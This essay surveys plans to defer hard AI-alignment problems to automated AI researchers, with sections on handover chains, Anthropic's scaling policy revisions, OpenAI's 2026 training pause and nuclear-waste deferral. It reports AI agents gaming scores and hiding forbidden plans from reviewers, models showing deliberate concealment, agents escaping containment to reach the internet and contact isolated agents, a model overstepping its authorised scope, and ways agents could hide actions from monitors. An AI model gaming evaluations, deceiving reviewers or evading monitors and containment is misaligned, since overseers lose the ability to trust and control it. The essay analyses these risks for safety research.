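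For each fault, four agents surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, and trained the faulty model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests, and the agents shared their results. The agents weren't allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

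The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score),

so a model that rose from 0.6 to 0.7 had closed a quarter of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third therefore scored zero, which discouraged the agents from perfecting one test and ignoring the others.

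The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their leading methods also worked on a test the agents didn't know about. The methods chosen for wider testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For almost every fault, the corrected models misbehaved less in longer conversations with an automated auditor. But the agents did not eliminate the faults. In two comparisons on sycophancy, agents with the full set-up closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

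Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, to spend up to eight hours each developing a method. The researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method overtook the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 an hour for each agent, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, not counting the computing power for training. One researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

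The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers had to submit their ideas untested, while the agents could learn from each failure and present the best of roughly 150 attempts, which also gave them more chances to get lucky. More surprisingly, the agents did no better in 30 runs that started from a human idea than in 30 where they chose their own direction.

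This is good evidence for the second premise, but only for problems where progress can be scored. Chen and colleagues chose these faults because public tests for them existed, and contrast them with scalable oversight and ELK, which are much harder to measure. The agents also rarely strayed far from the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained a model on its own better answers, an approach that built on a published technique. When another AI system rejected proposals that weren't novel enough, the agents produced ones that it rated as more novel than the human ideas. In the auditor's conversations, these proposals did much better than the usual methods for one fault and worse for another. Agents that mostly refine known methods could be very useful and still not find the concept needed to solve a deferred problem.

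OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the research priorities. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Even if OpenAI is right about both, a system that needs well-defined tasks can't yet take over problems that nobody has defined well. OpenAI's agents had also already broken into another company's systems in July. This shows that some dangerous abilities may arrive before the useful ones, though it was far from a loss of control over AI in general.

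### Trusting the first AI researchers

A trustworthy AI researcher must not be scheming. It must also work carefully on questions where nobody can check its answers, and a system with no hidden objective might still fail to do that.

In April 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. He expected that AI systems able to do expert research, if they arrived soon, would be similar to those models and might not scheme either. The evidence since then is mixed. Models still cheat on impossible tasks, although a model can cheat without pursuing any lasting objective. The signs of deliberate concealment that Anthropic found inside early versions of Claude Mythos Preview are more worrying.

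Chen and colleagues found that their agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might give it a better score. In others, agents wrote training data that imitated a test or concealed a forbidden plan from the reviewer. No cheating attempt became a reported result. The rate is low, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. The reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8, and copies of the same model may overlook the same things.

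Most plans for a handover involve the chain that Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which each generation of AI agents helps people assess the next. Agent N and its human colleagues estimate the probability that its successor, Agent N+1, is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. The plan assumes that the first agent isn't scheming and that each agent is only a little more capable than the last, so that each can do the research needed to assess its successor.

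Chen and colleagues tried a small version of one such step. They had Claude Sonnet 5 correct a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score in the automated audit to 65%. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. But the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the audit covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to correct.

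The success of a long chain of AI systems, each building the next, depends on whether mistakes shrink or grow along it. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a Redwood Research essay by Ryan Greenblatt, discusses "deference", a handover in which AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. It describes a hoped-for "Basin of Good Deference": if the first systems are aligned, wise and competent enough, they will make their successors more so, and early imperfections will shrink, as a ball released off-centre in a basin rolls towards the bottom. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but says it may be very hard to get into.

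An invented example shows how much the chain's chance of success depends on whether the risk falls or rises from step to step. Suppose the chain has ten steps, and the first has a 5% chance of going fatally wrong. If every later step is equally risky, the whole chain succeeds 60% of the time. If each agent halves the risk of the next step, it succeeds 90% of the time. If the risk grows by a quarter at each step, because more capable systems are harder to assess, it succeeds only 15% of the time.

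Staying in the basin also takes work, which Greenblatt describes as a tax. He measures it as the effort needed to keep a system of a given capability safe to hand over to, relative to the effort needed to reach that capability. If AI researchers need two months to build the next system, a tax of 50% adds one month of safety work, and a tax of 1,000% adds twenty. Greenblatt thinks the tax could be negligible or as high as 1,000%, though he expects it to become small eventually. A company with a one-month lead over its rivals would have time for the safety work at 50%. At 1,000%, it would need its AI systems to gain more time, for example by helping to negotiate a slowdown.

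In the same essay, published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt tentatively puts the chance that the AI systems would manage the risks successfully at ">90%?", given a good start and a small or moderate lead, such as one month. He also writes that a rushed handover "poses huge risks" and that more time for safety work would be much better. Both can be true because a company in a hurry may not get the good start that the estimate assumes. If it had a 50% chance of a good start, and a bad start meant failure, a 90% estimate would fall to 45%.

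Greenblatt also mostly assumes in the essay that developers have dealt with scheming separately. He thinks that for a careful developer with months to spare, most of the remaining danger would come from scheming. His estimate therefore does not support the claim that present methods are good enough to prevent scheming.

His standard for the first systems' judgement is easier to meet. He would accept systems that reason about as well as thoughtful people in AI safety, and names both Rohin Shah and Nate Soares as good enough, although they disagree enormously. He thinks bad choices within that range would usually waste time rather than cause a catastrophe, and that experiments could settle many of the disagreements. This seems optimistic, because Soares and Shah disagree about whether testing weaker systems shows that stronger ones will be safe, and an AI system in charge of a handover would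 have to decide that question. If Soares is right, a system that reasoned like Shah could continue when it should stop.

### Judging research that people did not do

Leike told 80,000 Hours in a 2023 interview that for many tasks, including alignment research, evaluating work is easier than producing it. He had also argued that if people can't recognise a good alignment proposal from an AI system, they can't recognise one from a human colleague either, so the difficulty isn't unique to handing the work to AI systems.

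According to Carlsmith, people who read a colleague's paper also have evidence about the colleague, such as years of seeing her try to get things right. When an AI system writes the paper, they may have much less evidence of this kind about the author, so they have to learn more from the paper itself.

How much a paper can tell them depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds by how people evaluate them.

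| Kind of work | How people judge it | Example in alignment | People's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a score | They see whether the number goes up | Making a model less sycophantic | Good |
| Empirical science | They run experiments, test predictions and sometimes check proofs | Experiments on which oversight methods work | Fairly good |
| Conceptual work | They think and argue about it | Google DeepMind's overall safety plan | Weak, with disagreements that last |

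A big theoretical idea isn't always conceptual in this sense. Einstein's theory of relativity, for example, counts as empirical science because physicists could test its predictions.

Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical work first. Thousands of automated researchers could run experiments to find out which oversight methods catch errors, how models behave on tasks unlike their training, and how to detect scheming. People could then use the best methods to judge conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build the first automated researchers without a major conceptual advance, though he thinks a safe superintelligence will later require more conceptual work. Companies also have commercial reasons to learn to judge AI-generated research in biology or physics, and some of what they learn should carry over to alignment.

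This is the best argument for a partial handover, but even empirical research can be hard to check. An experiment can be repeatable and still not measure what it is meant to measure. A person can usually confirm an AI system's report that a paper rests on a hidden assumption, but if the system reports that it found nothing wrong, the person can't tell whether it looked properly.

Bowkis and colleagues think handing the unsolved problems to AI systems could cause a disaster even if no AI system is scheming. A handover can fail because the agents sabotage the research, or because nobody finds a solution, in which case everyone at least knows they have failed. Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on a third possibility, in which the research contains serious errors, nobody notices, and developers wrongly conclude that the next system is safe.

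They expect such errors in tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. One such task is judging how much a safety test reveals about a system's behaviour in real use, since nobody can release a dangerous system to find out. Another is combining many pieces of evidence into a single estimate of risk.

The second task can go badly wrong even if every paper is competent. Suppose a reviewer begins by thinking that Agent N+1 is as likely to be scheming as not, and then reads ten papers that each report a reassuring test. A safe agent always passes these tests, and a scheming one passes each of them half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent passes all ten about once in a thousand tries, and the reviewer can put the risk at 0.1%. But suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, that the theory has a 10% chance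 of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming agent passes every test. The risk is then about 9%, some ninety times higher. (The figures are invented; the example of ten papers that share an assumption comes from Bowkis and colleagues.)

People make mistakes like this too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to spot:

- Developers train AI systems to produce work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones those judges miss.
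- AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
- Agents that share training data, or are copies of one model, are likely to share errors as well, so their agreement means less than agreement between independent people.
- They can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and the links between results become harder to trace.
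- Some of their arguments may rely on concepts that people can't follow.

These are reasons to expect a problem, not measurements of one. The first seems the strongest, because it follows from how developers train the systems and should become more serious as the training improves. A developer could partly avoid shared errors by using reviewers from several companies, though models trained on much the same text would still have a lot in common.

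Scalable oversight is supposed to help by breaking a hard judgement into easier ones. Carlsmith doubts that this always works, because a crowd of untrained workers probably couldn't judge a new string theory paper even if someone divided it into small questions and AI systems debated each one in front of them. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing methods have no good way to combine the answers when their uncertainties are linked, as in the example of the ten papers.

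One proposed experiment is to give agents the notes from a finished project that is too recent to be in their training data, and measure how often they reach the right conclusion. Another proposal is to have an agent replace a huge body of research with a few new experiments, chosen so that another agent could predict the rest of the results from them. People would then have much less to check.

The fourth premise also allows that people may not need to check the answers if they have enough reason to trust the system that produced them. Developers could test an AI researcher on problems where they know the right answer, then rely on it to behave equally well where they don't. In a full handover, they would have little choice but to do this. Redwood Research warns that the real task would be larger than any test, perhaps with hundreds of thousands of copies working for months, and that some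 decisions would be too risky to rehearse. Greenblatt expects such testing to be useful but hard, and probably a "huge mess" if developers have only a few months for it.

### Which problems a handover can postpone

Even if all four premises are true, it doesn't follow that every hard problem can wait. People can't leave scheming and scalable oversight entirely to AI systems, because they need at least partial answers to both before they can trust what those systems tell them. Soares and Fallenstein made the same point about corrigibility in 2014. It's less clear whether ELK can wait. Leike is probably right that an AI system can do useful experiments without revealing everything it knows, but once people can no longer check its conclusions, they need to know whether it is withholding something.

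Planning to hand research over to AI systems is a better reason to postpone a problem if people can start the handover without solving it. Fully reverse-engineering neural networks may be one such problem, if people can use simpler tools to tell whether the first AI systems doing the research are safe. The general theory of how an agent should make decisions may be another, although Greenblatt wants the systems to reason sensibly about decision theory and says he isn't sure what that would involve.

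Work on a postponed problem can also make the handover more likely to succeed. Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field, with few examples of good research for AI systems to learn from and few experts to correct them. People who work on hard problems now supply examples and become better judges, and their finished projects can be used to test AI systems. A team that starts now can still switch to AI researchers when they arrive, as long as switching is easy.

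Some of the preparation will probably happen without special effort. Redwood Research expects companies to make AI systems follow instructions on short tasks that are easy to check, because customers will pay for that. Companies have no such incentive to eliminate scheming, since a scheming system that is waiting for an opportunity to act looks at least as good to a customer as an honest one. Safety researchers should therefore not rely on commercial developers to solve scheming.

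The date of a handover may also depend more on competition than on evidence. Greenblatt compares the risk of handing over with the risk of the alternatives, which look worse as time runs out. He thinks it could make sense to hand over even to systems that are probably scheming if very little time is left. Anyone who defers a problem until AI systems can solve it safely should therefore allow for people handing it over sooner.

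The AI systems doing the research might conclude that their company should slow down, but its leaders could overrule them. In one of Greenblatt's examples, the leaders would prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% chance of AI takeover, to a 20% chance of building it with no takeover risk. Handing the problems to well-aligned systems would be much less valuable at that company, because the systems could find that a problem needed another year and the leaders could refuse to wait.

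## What goes ahead while the problem waits

Company leaders who refuse to wait another year for an answer can release a system without it. How much harm this does depends on whether the system needs the answer. Mathematicians could leave Fermat's Last Theorem unproved for three centuries because nobody had built anything that relied on it. A deferral becomes harmful when people build and keep using something that will need the answer, as the United States did with nuclear power.

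### Reactors without a repository

In December 1957 the first full-scale commercial nuclear plant in the United States began supplying electricity at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Earlier that year a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had concluded that the industry could bury its radioactive waste safely, most promisingly in salt beds. Because experts expected this to work, it seemed reasonable to build reactors first and find a burial site later. The Atomic Energy Commission picked a salt mine at Lyons, Kansas, in 1970 but abandoned it about two years later, partly because old boreholes could have let water in.

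A 1982 law required the US federal government to start taking used nuclear fuel from power companies by 31 January 1998, in return for a fee of a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. In 1987 Congress narrowed the search for a repository site to Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The state fought the choice for decades, the Obama administration tried to withdraw the licence application in 2010, and Congress stopped funding the project. The country still has no repository for this fuel. About 90,000 tonnes of it sit at more than 70 sites, and the government has paid the companies over $10 billion in damages for missing the 1998 deadline.

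In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said it would not keep licensing reactors unless it was reasonably confident that the waste could be disposed of safely in due course. In 1984 it expected a repository by 2007 to 2009, in 1990 by 2025, and in 2010 "when necessary". A federal court threw out the last finding in 2012. The commission then issued no new reactor licences for about two years, until it had finished an analysis that allowed for the possibility that no repository would ever open. Repeatedly extending a deadline as it approaches is one sign of a stall.

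In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of the waste. The government has not approved one since. The ban meant that nobody could postpone the waste problem and expand the industry there at the same time, but the state probably burned more gas as a result.

Finland, like the United States, started its reactors before it had anywhere to put the waste. But in 1983 its government set a timetable to choose a site by 2000 and begin burying waste around 2020. The power companies set up a firm, Posiva, to build the repository at Olkiluoto, where the local council had the power to veto it but agreed to it. Posiva applied for an operating licence at the end of 2021 and began a trial run without spent fuel in 2024. In 2025 it was still waiting for the licence, about five years behind a schedule that had covered nearly forty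 years.

The comparison between nuclear waste and AI fails in several ways, most of which make AI look worse. Used fuel becomes less radioactive over time and stays in its cask. Engineers knew roughly what a repository should look like, but nobody knows what a solution to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) looks like. American reactors add waste at a fairly steady rate of about 2,000 tonnes a year, while companies are using AI systems much more each year and the systems are becoming more capable.

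Waiting is more dangerous when the yearly risk is growing. Suppose an unsolved flaw has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in the first year. If the yearly risk stays the same, the total risk over five years is about 0.5%. If it doubles every year, the total is about 3.1%. More than half of that comes in the fifth year, so solving the problem a year sooner, or not using the system that year, would cut the total risk by about half.

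### Safeguards that wait for a capability

AI companies have tried postponing a safeguard until a stated capability appears, rather than setting a fixed date for it. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains the idea. Its author, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that ordinary users couldn't easily get that help, and would delay the model if necessary. People who disagree about how soon models will have this ability can still agree on what to do if they do, and companies needn't build protections against abilities that models may never have.

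This is a return condition in the strict sense, because the developer names the observation in advance. But the observation must come early enough to leave time for the work. Suppose a safeguard takes two years to build, and the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every four months. That length will double six times in two years. If the safeguard has to be ready for systems that can do 64-hour tasks, work on it must start when systems can do one-hour tasks, when the danger may still look remote.

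Anthropic (2023) adopted commitments of this kind in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set up AI Safety Levels loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company's models were at level 2 at the time. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

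Anthropic also built in some warning time. It planned to test a model every three months, and whenever its effective computing power had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the warning threshold at a sixth of the computing power at which the model would become dangerous. A model just below the threshold could therefore reach at most two-thirds of the dangerous level by the next test. If a model crossed the threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training. In a separate document, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called this commitment to pause perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy.

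Anthropic left level 4 undefined because it expected any definition to change with experience, and compared the exercise to "building the airplane while flying it". Its published guess was that a level 4 model might be the main source of national security risk in some area, such as cyberattacks, and that the developer might have to present an "affirmative case" that the model would not strategically undermine safety measures. Protecting such a model from theft would probably need several years of planning. Anthropic promised to define the level 4 tests before it first trained a level 3 model.

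As written, this was a good deferral. Anthropic had said why it couldn't write the definition yet, recorded what was missing, and tied the missing work to an event it would almost certainly notice.

### What Anthropic dropped

Anthropic changed the terms as the event came closer. In October 2024 it removed the sixfold margin, because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a margin should be, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It also admitted on its page of policy updates (2026) that, under the old rules, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability.

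In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below, though that month's version of its policy (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic said it made the change because dangerous abilities don't come neatly grouped into levels. This is plausible, and the same revision added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons such as biological or nuclear ones. But Anthropic switched on its level 3 safeguards in May, less than two months later, and in February 2026 it still described level 4 and everything above it as largely undefined.

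Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went further and dropped the unconditional commitment to pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic (2026) explained in an accompanying post that it had expected clear thresholds but found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue strongly that they were safe, but the results didn't prove that they were dangerous. Laboratory trials could in principle settle the question, but they took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

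Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and some of the safeguards it had imagined for the higher levels looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, a research institute, says its strictest standard for protecting a model from theft is "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

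Anthropic deserves credit for explaining all this openly. Its experience also shows a general weakness in if-then commitments. A company can name a capability in advance and still be unable to tell when a model has it. The uncertainty is greatest near the threshold, where the answer matters most.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay, but only in certain circumstances. It defines a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments and it can't yet match them.

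Both conditions are hard to check. METR's main estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is close to the twofold threshold, but it varies widely with the method of analysis. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic's threshold concerns what a model could do and METR measured what happened. The clear-lead condition also wouldn't require anyone to delay in a close race, when companies are most tempted to rush. If three companies are within two months of one another, for example, none of them has a clear lead.

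In return, Anthropic promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some cases, and a roadmap of safety goals on which it grades itself. In April it announced that it had met two of the goals. This resembles the public score that Lakatos wanted scientists to keep, and the outside reviewers partly address the worry that people leave out their own defeats. But a score doesn't stop the company from going ahead, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has basically replaced hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable, and that it changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

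In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. That freedom is worth having, but any company has it even without a policy. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

### The pauses of 2026

After a shorter interruption to part of its training in August 2026, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September because one of them had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

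The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, during the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems, reached the live internet, and discovered ways to communicate with agents that were supposed to be isolated from them. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its networks, and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their actions from its monitors.

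OpenAI restarted training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, as The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

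OpenAI did pause, and it used the time for real work. Attacking one's own defences is a sensible way to decide whether they are good enough. But confidence is a loose condition for resuming when the company that judges its own confidence also loses money during the pause. The work also dealt only with containment. Better containment doesn't explain why a model tries to get past it, and OpenAI resumed training with that question still open.

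Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Withholding a release protects the public from misuse, but other dangers remain. Anthropic's 2023 policy distinguished the risks of deploying a model from the risks of merely having one, which could be stolen or escape during internal use.

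### Who should wait, and for what

MIRI thinks AI developers, rather than safety researchers, should wait. It wants governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until understanding of the relevant science has "drastically changed" and such systems can be kept away from malicious or careless users. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) wrote that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely without an international suspension of frontier research.

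MIRI admits that regulators may find it hard to tell when it is safe to resume. This is a serious difficulty because a halt with no recognisable end is hard to agree on or lift. A reader of its plans worried about a related case, in which researchers seem to make progress on alignment and most people can't tell whether it is real. MIRI's second choice is an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project if governments later decide they must. Governments could build one without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

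Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for much less in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted "an extra year or two", and proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed that the industry should pace itself.

Slowing AI progress by a year or two could help safety research a lot. A project with six one-year stages could finish if it had six years instead of five. A slowdown would delay both the AI tools that safety researchers are waiting for and the dangerous systems, but it could still lengthen the time between them. If AIs that can do useful research would otherwise arrive only a few weeks before systems that people can't control, those weeks could become months. But an extra year would do little for a field that needs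 ninety more, which is roughly what Wentworth's estimate for interpretability implies.

People who call stopping infeasible mostly mean that one developer can't stop alone. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

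The argument is reasonable if a company's rivals are close behind and less careful, but each company can say this about the others, as in any free-rider problem. It is also at least as strong an argument for a collective halt as against a unilateral one. MIRI and Anthropic agree that one company can't solve the problem by stopping, but disagree about how dangerous it is to continue until everybody stops.

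| Who set the condition | What stops | What lets it go ahead | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 1976 | New nuclear plants | A federally approved way to dispose of the waste | A state commission |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Training or releasing a model that reaches a new level | The safeguards for that level | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Work on highly capable models, but only if it has a clear lead or all rivals can show they are safe | A strong safety argument, a standard that matches its rivals', or the loss of its lead | Anthropic, with outside reviewers in some cases |
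| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training of its most capable models | Confidence in new safeguards | OpenAI |
| MIRI's proposal | Progress towards smarter-than-human AI anywhere | A drastic change in scientific understanding, and security against misuse | Governments |

California's commission doesn't sell electricity, so it loses no money by finding that the condition is still unmet. An AI company that judges whether it has met its own condition has a strong financial reason to find that it has.

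### Problems that leaders can't see

All these conditions depend on somebody noticing a problem. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that this changes which problems researchers should postpone. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure or commonly overlooked. Leaders are unlikely to release a system while a legible problem looks unsolved, but they may well release one with an unsolved illegible problem.

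Suppose that researchers will solve a visible problem in five years and an obscure one in seven, and that leaders wait only for the visible one. They release the system in year five, two years too early. If more researchers join the visible problem and solve it in three years, the leaders release the system four years too early, so solving the visible problem sooner has made things worse. If somebody instead explains the obscure problem well enough for the leaders to understand it, they wait until year seven. Dai therefore thinks that making an obscure problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

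The argument depends on leaders waiting until the problems they can see are solved. One reader doubted that they would, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders in the example will release the system in year four whatever happens, solving the visible problem by year three only makes the release safer. OpenAI's September pause is some evidence for Dai, since a visible failure did stop training. But the pause lasted only 11 days, so the effect he describes may be real but quite small.

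Dai also considers a counterargument he attributes to Paul Christiano, that researchers may have to solve a visible problem before they can solve an obscure one. Learning to align today's models, for example, may teach people what they need to know to align much more capable ones. Dai replies that there may be even more obscure problems that would be safer to work on. Another reader complained that progress on visible problems often makes the obscure ones worse. The reader's main example was training models on people's ratings, which makes the models more pleasant to use but can make their faults harder to see.

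Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* lists obscure problems, including people's tendency to neglect risks when they are trying to do good, and the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy before anyone relies on them for safety research. He found it hard not to feel somewhat hopeless about explaining all of these problems to the people who matter, and hoped that future AI advisers might understand them better. Relying on those advisers would also be a handover, and it would work only if they were already good at philosophy.

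A sceptical reader suspected that many such problems had been neglected for good reason, and that Dai's advice would draw scarce researchers into fruitless speculation. The reader also argued that people could defer most of the philosophical questions until they had built a corrigible AI to help answer them.

### Problems that research may not solve in time

*Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* rejects this plan. It concerns problems that would remain even if developers knew how to align a superintelligence, such as the treatment of animals and AI systems, mass unemployment, and the seizure of power by a small group. Developers could fix the superintelligence's values permanently, but they would need to answer the moral questions beforehand. They could instead make it corrigible, which would leave time for reflection but let whoever controlled it use it to take over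 the world. So people would have to solve at least the problems of misuse and concentrated power first.

One critic replied that these problems are more political than theoretical. If a superintelligence faithfully served someone who cared about animals or unemployment, it would take care of them. The remaining task would be like a very high-stakes election, difficult but not mysterious. The essay's author answered that power-hungry people would almost certainly win such a contest. This seems too confident, but the critic's reply doesn't justify the deferral either, because somebody would have to win the election before anyone switched the system on.

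The same author's earlier essay, *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, first appeared in November 2025 and took its present title in 2026. It makes the more unusual claim that working on these problems directly is also a mistake if AI transforms the world within a decade. Some comparable questions in philosophy have seen little progress in 300 years, so another ten are unlikely to be enough. There are also many such problems, of which the essay lists eight, and failing to solve any one could be catastrophic. If researchers had an 80% chance of solving each of the eight in time, and the chances were independent, their chance of solving them all would be only 17%.

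That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because some of the eight overlap and not every failure would be a catastrophe. A reader objected that several of them, such as misuse and the treatment of animals, are mostly questions of governance that people could settle without a philosophical breakthrough. But the essay seems right that a research agenda should estimate how long the research will take and say what to do if there isn't enough time to finish it.

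One difficulty with leaving the problems to AI systems is that developers can't easily train a model to be good at philosophy. Experts can tell Kant's work from an undergraduate's, but they don't agree enough to train a model on finer judgments, such as whether Kant was better than Hume. According to the essay, AI systems will probably become good at AI research sooner, in which case superintelligence would arrive before the philosophical work was done.

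It prefers a pause but doubts whether anyone can achieve one. A commenter on the later essay would rather pause once AI systems can greatly speed up the work. Each month of the pause would then accomplish more, but people would have to stop when continuing is most profitable. The earlier essay concedes that a pause might also achieve little, because most people don't care much about problems such as the welfare of AI systems and might not use the extra time to work on them.
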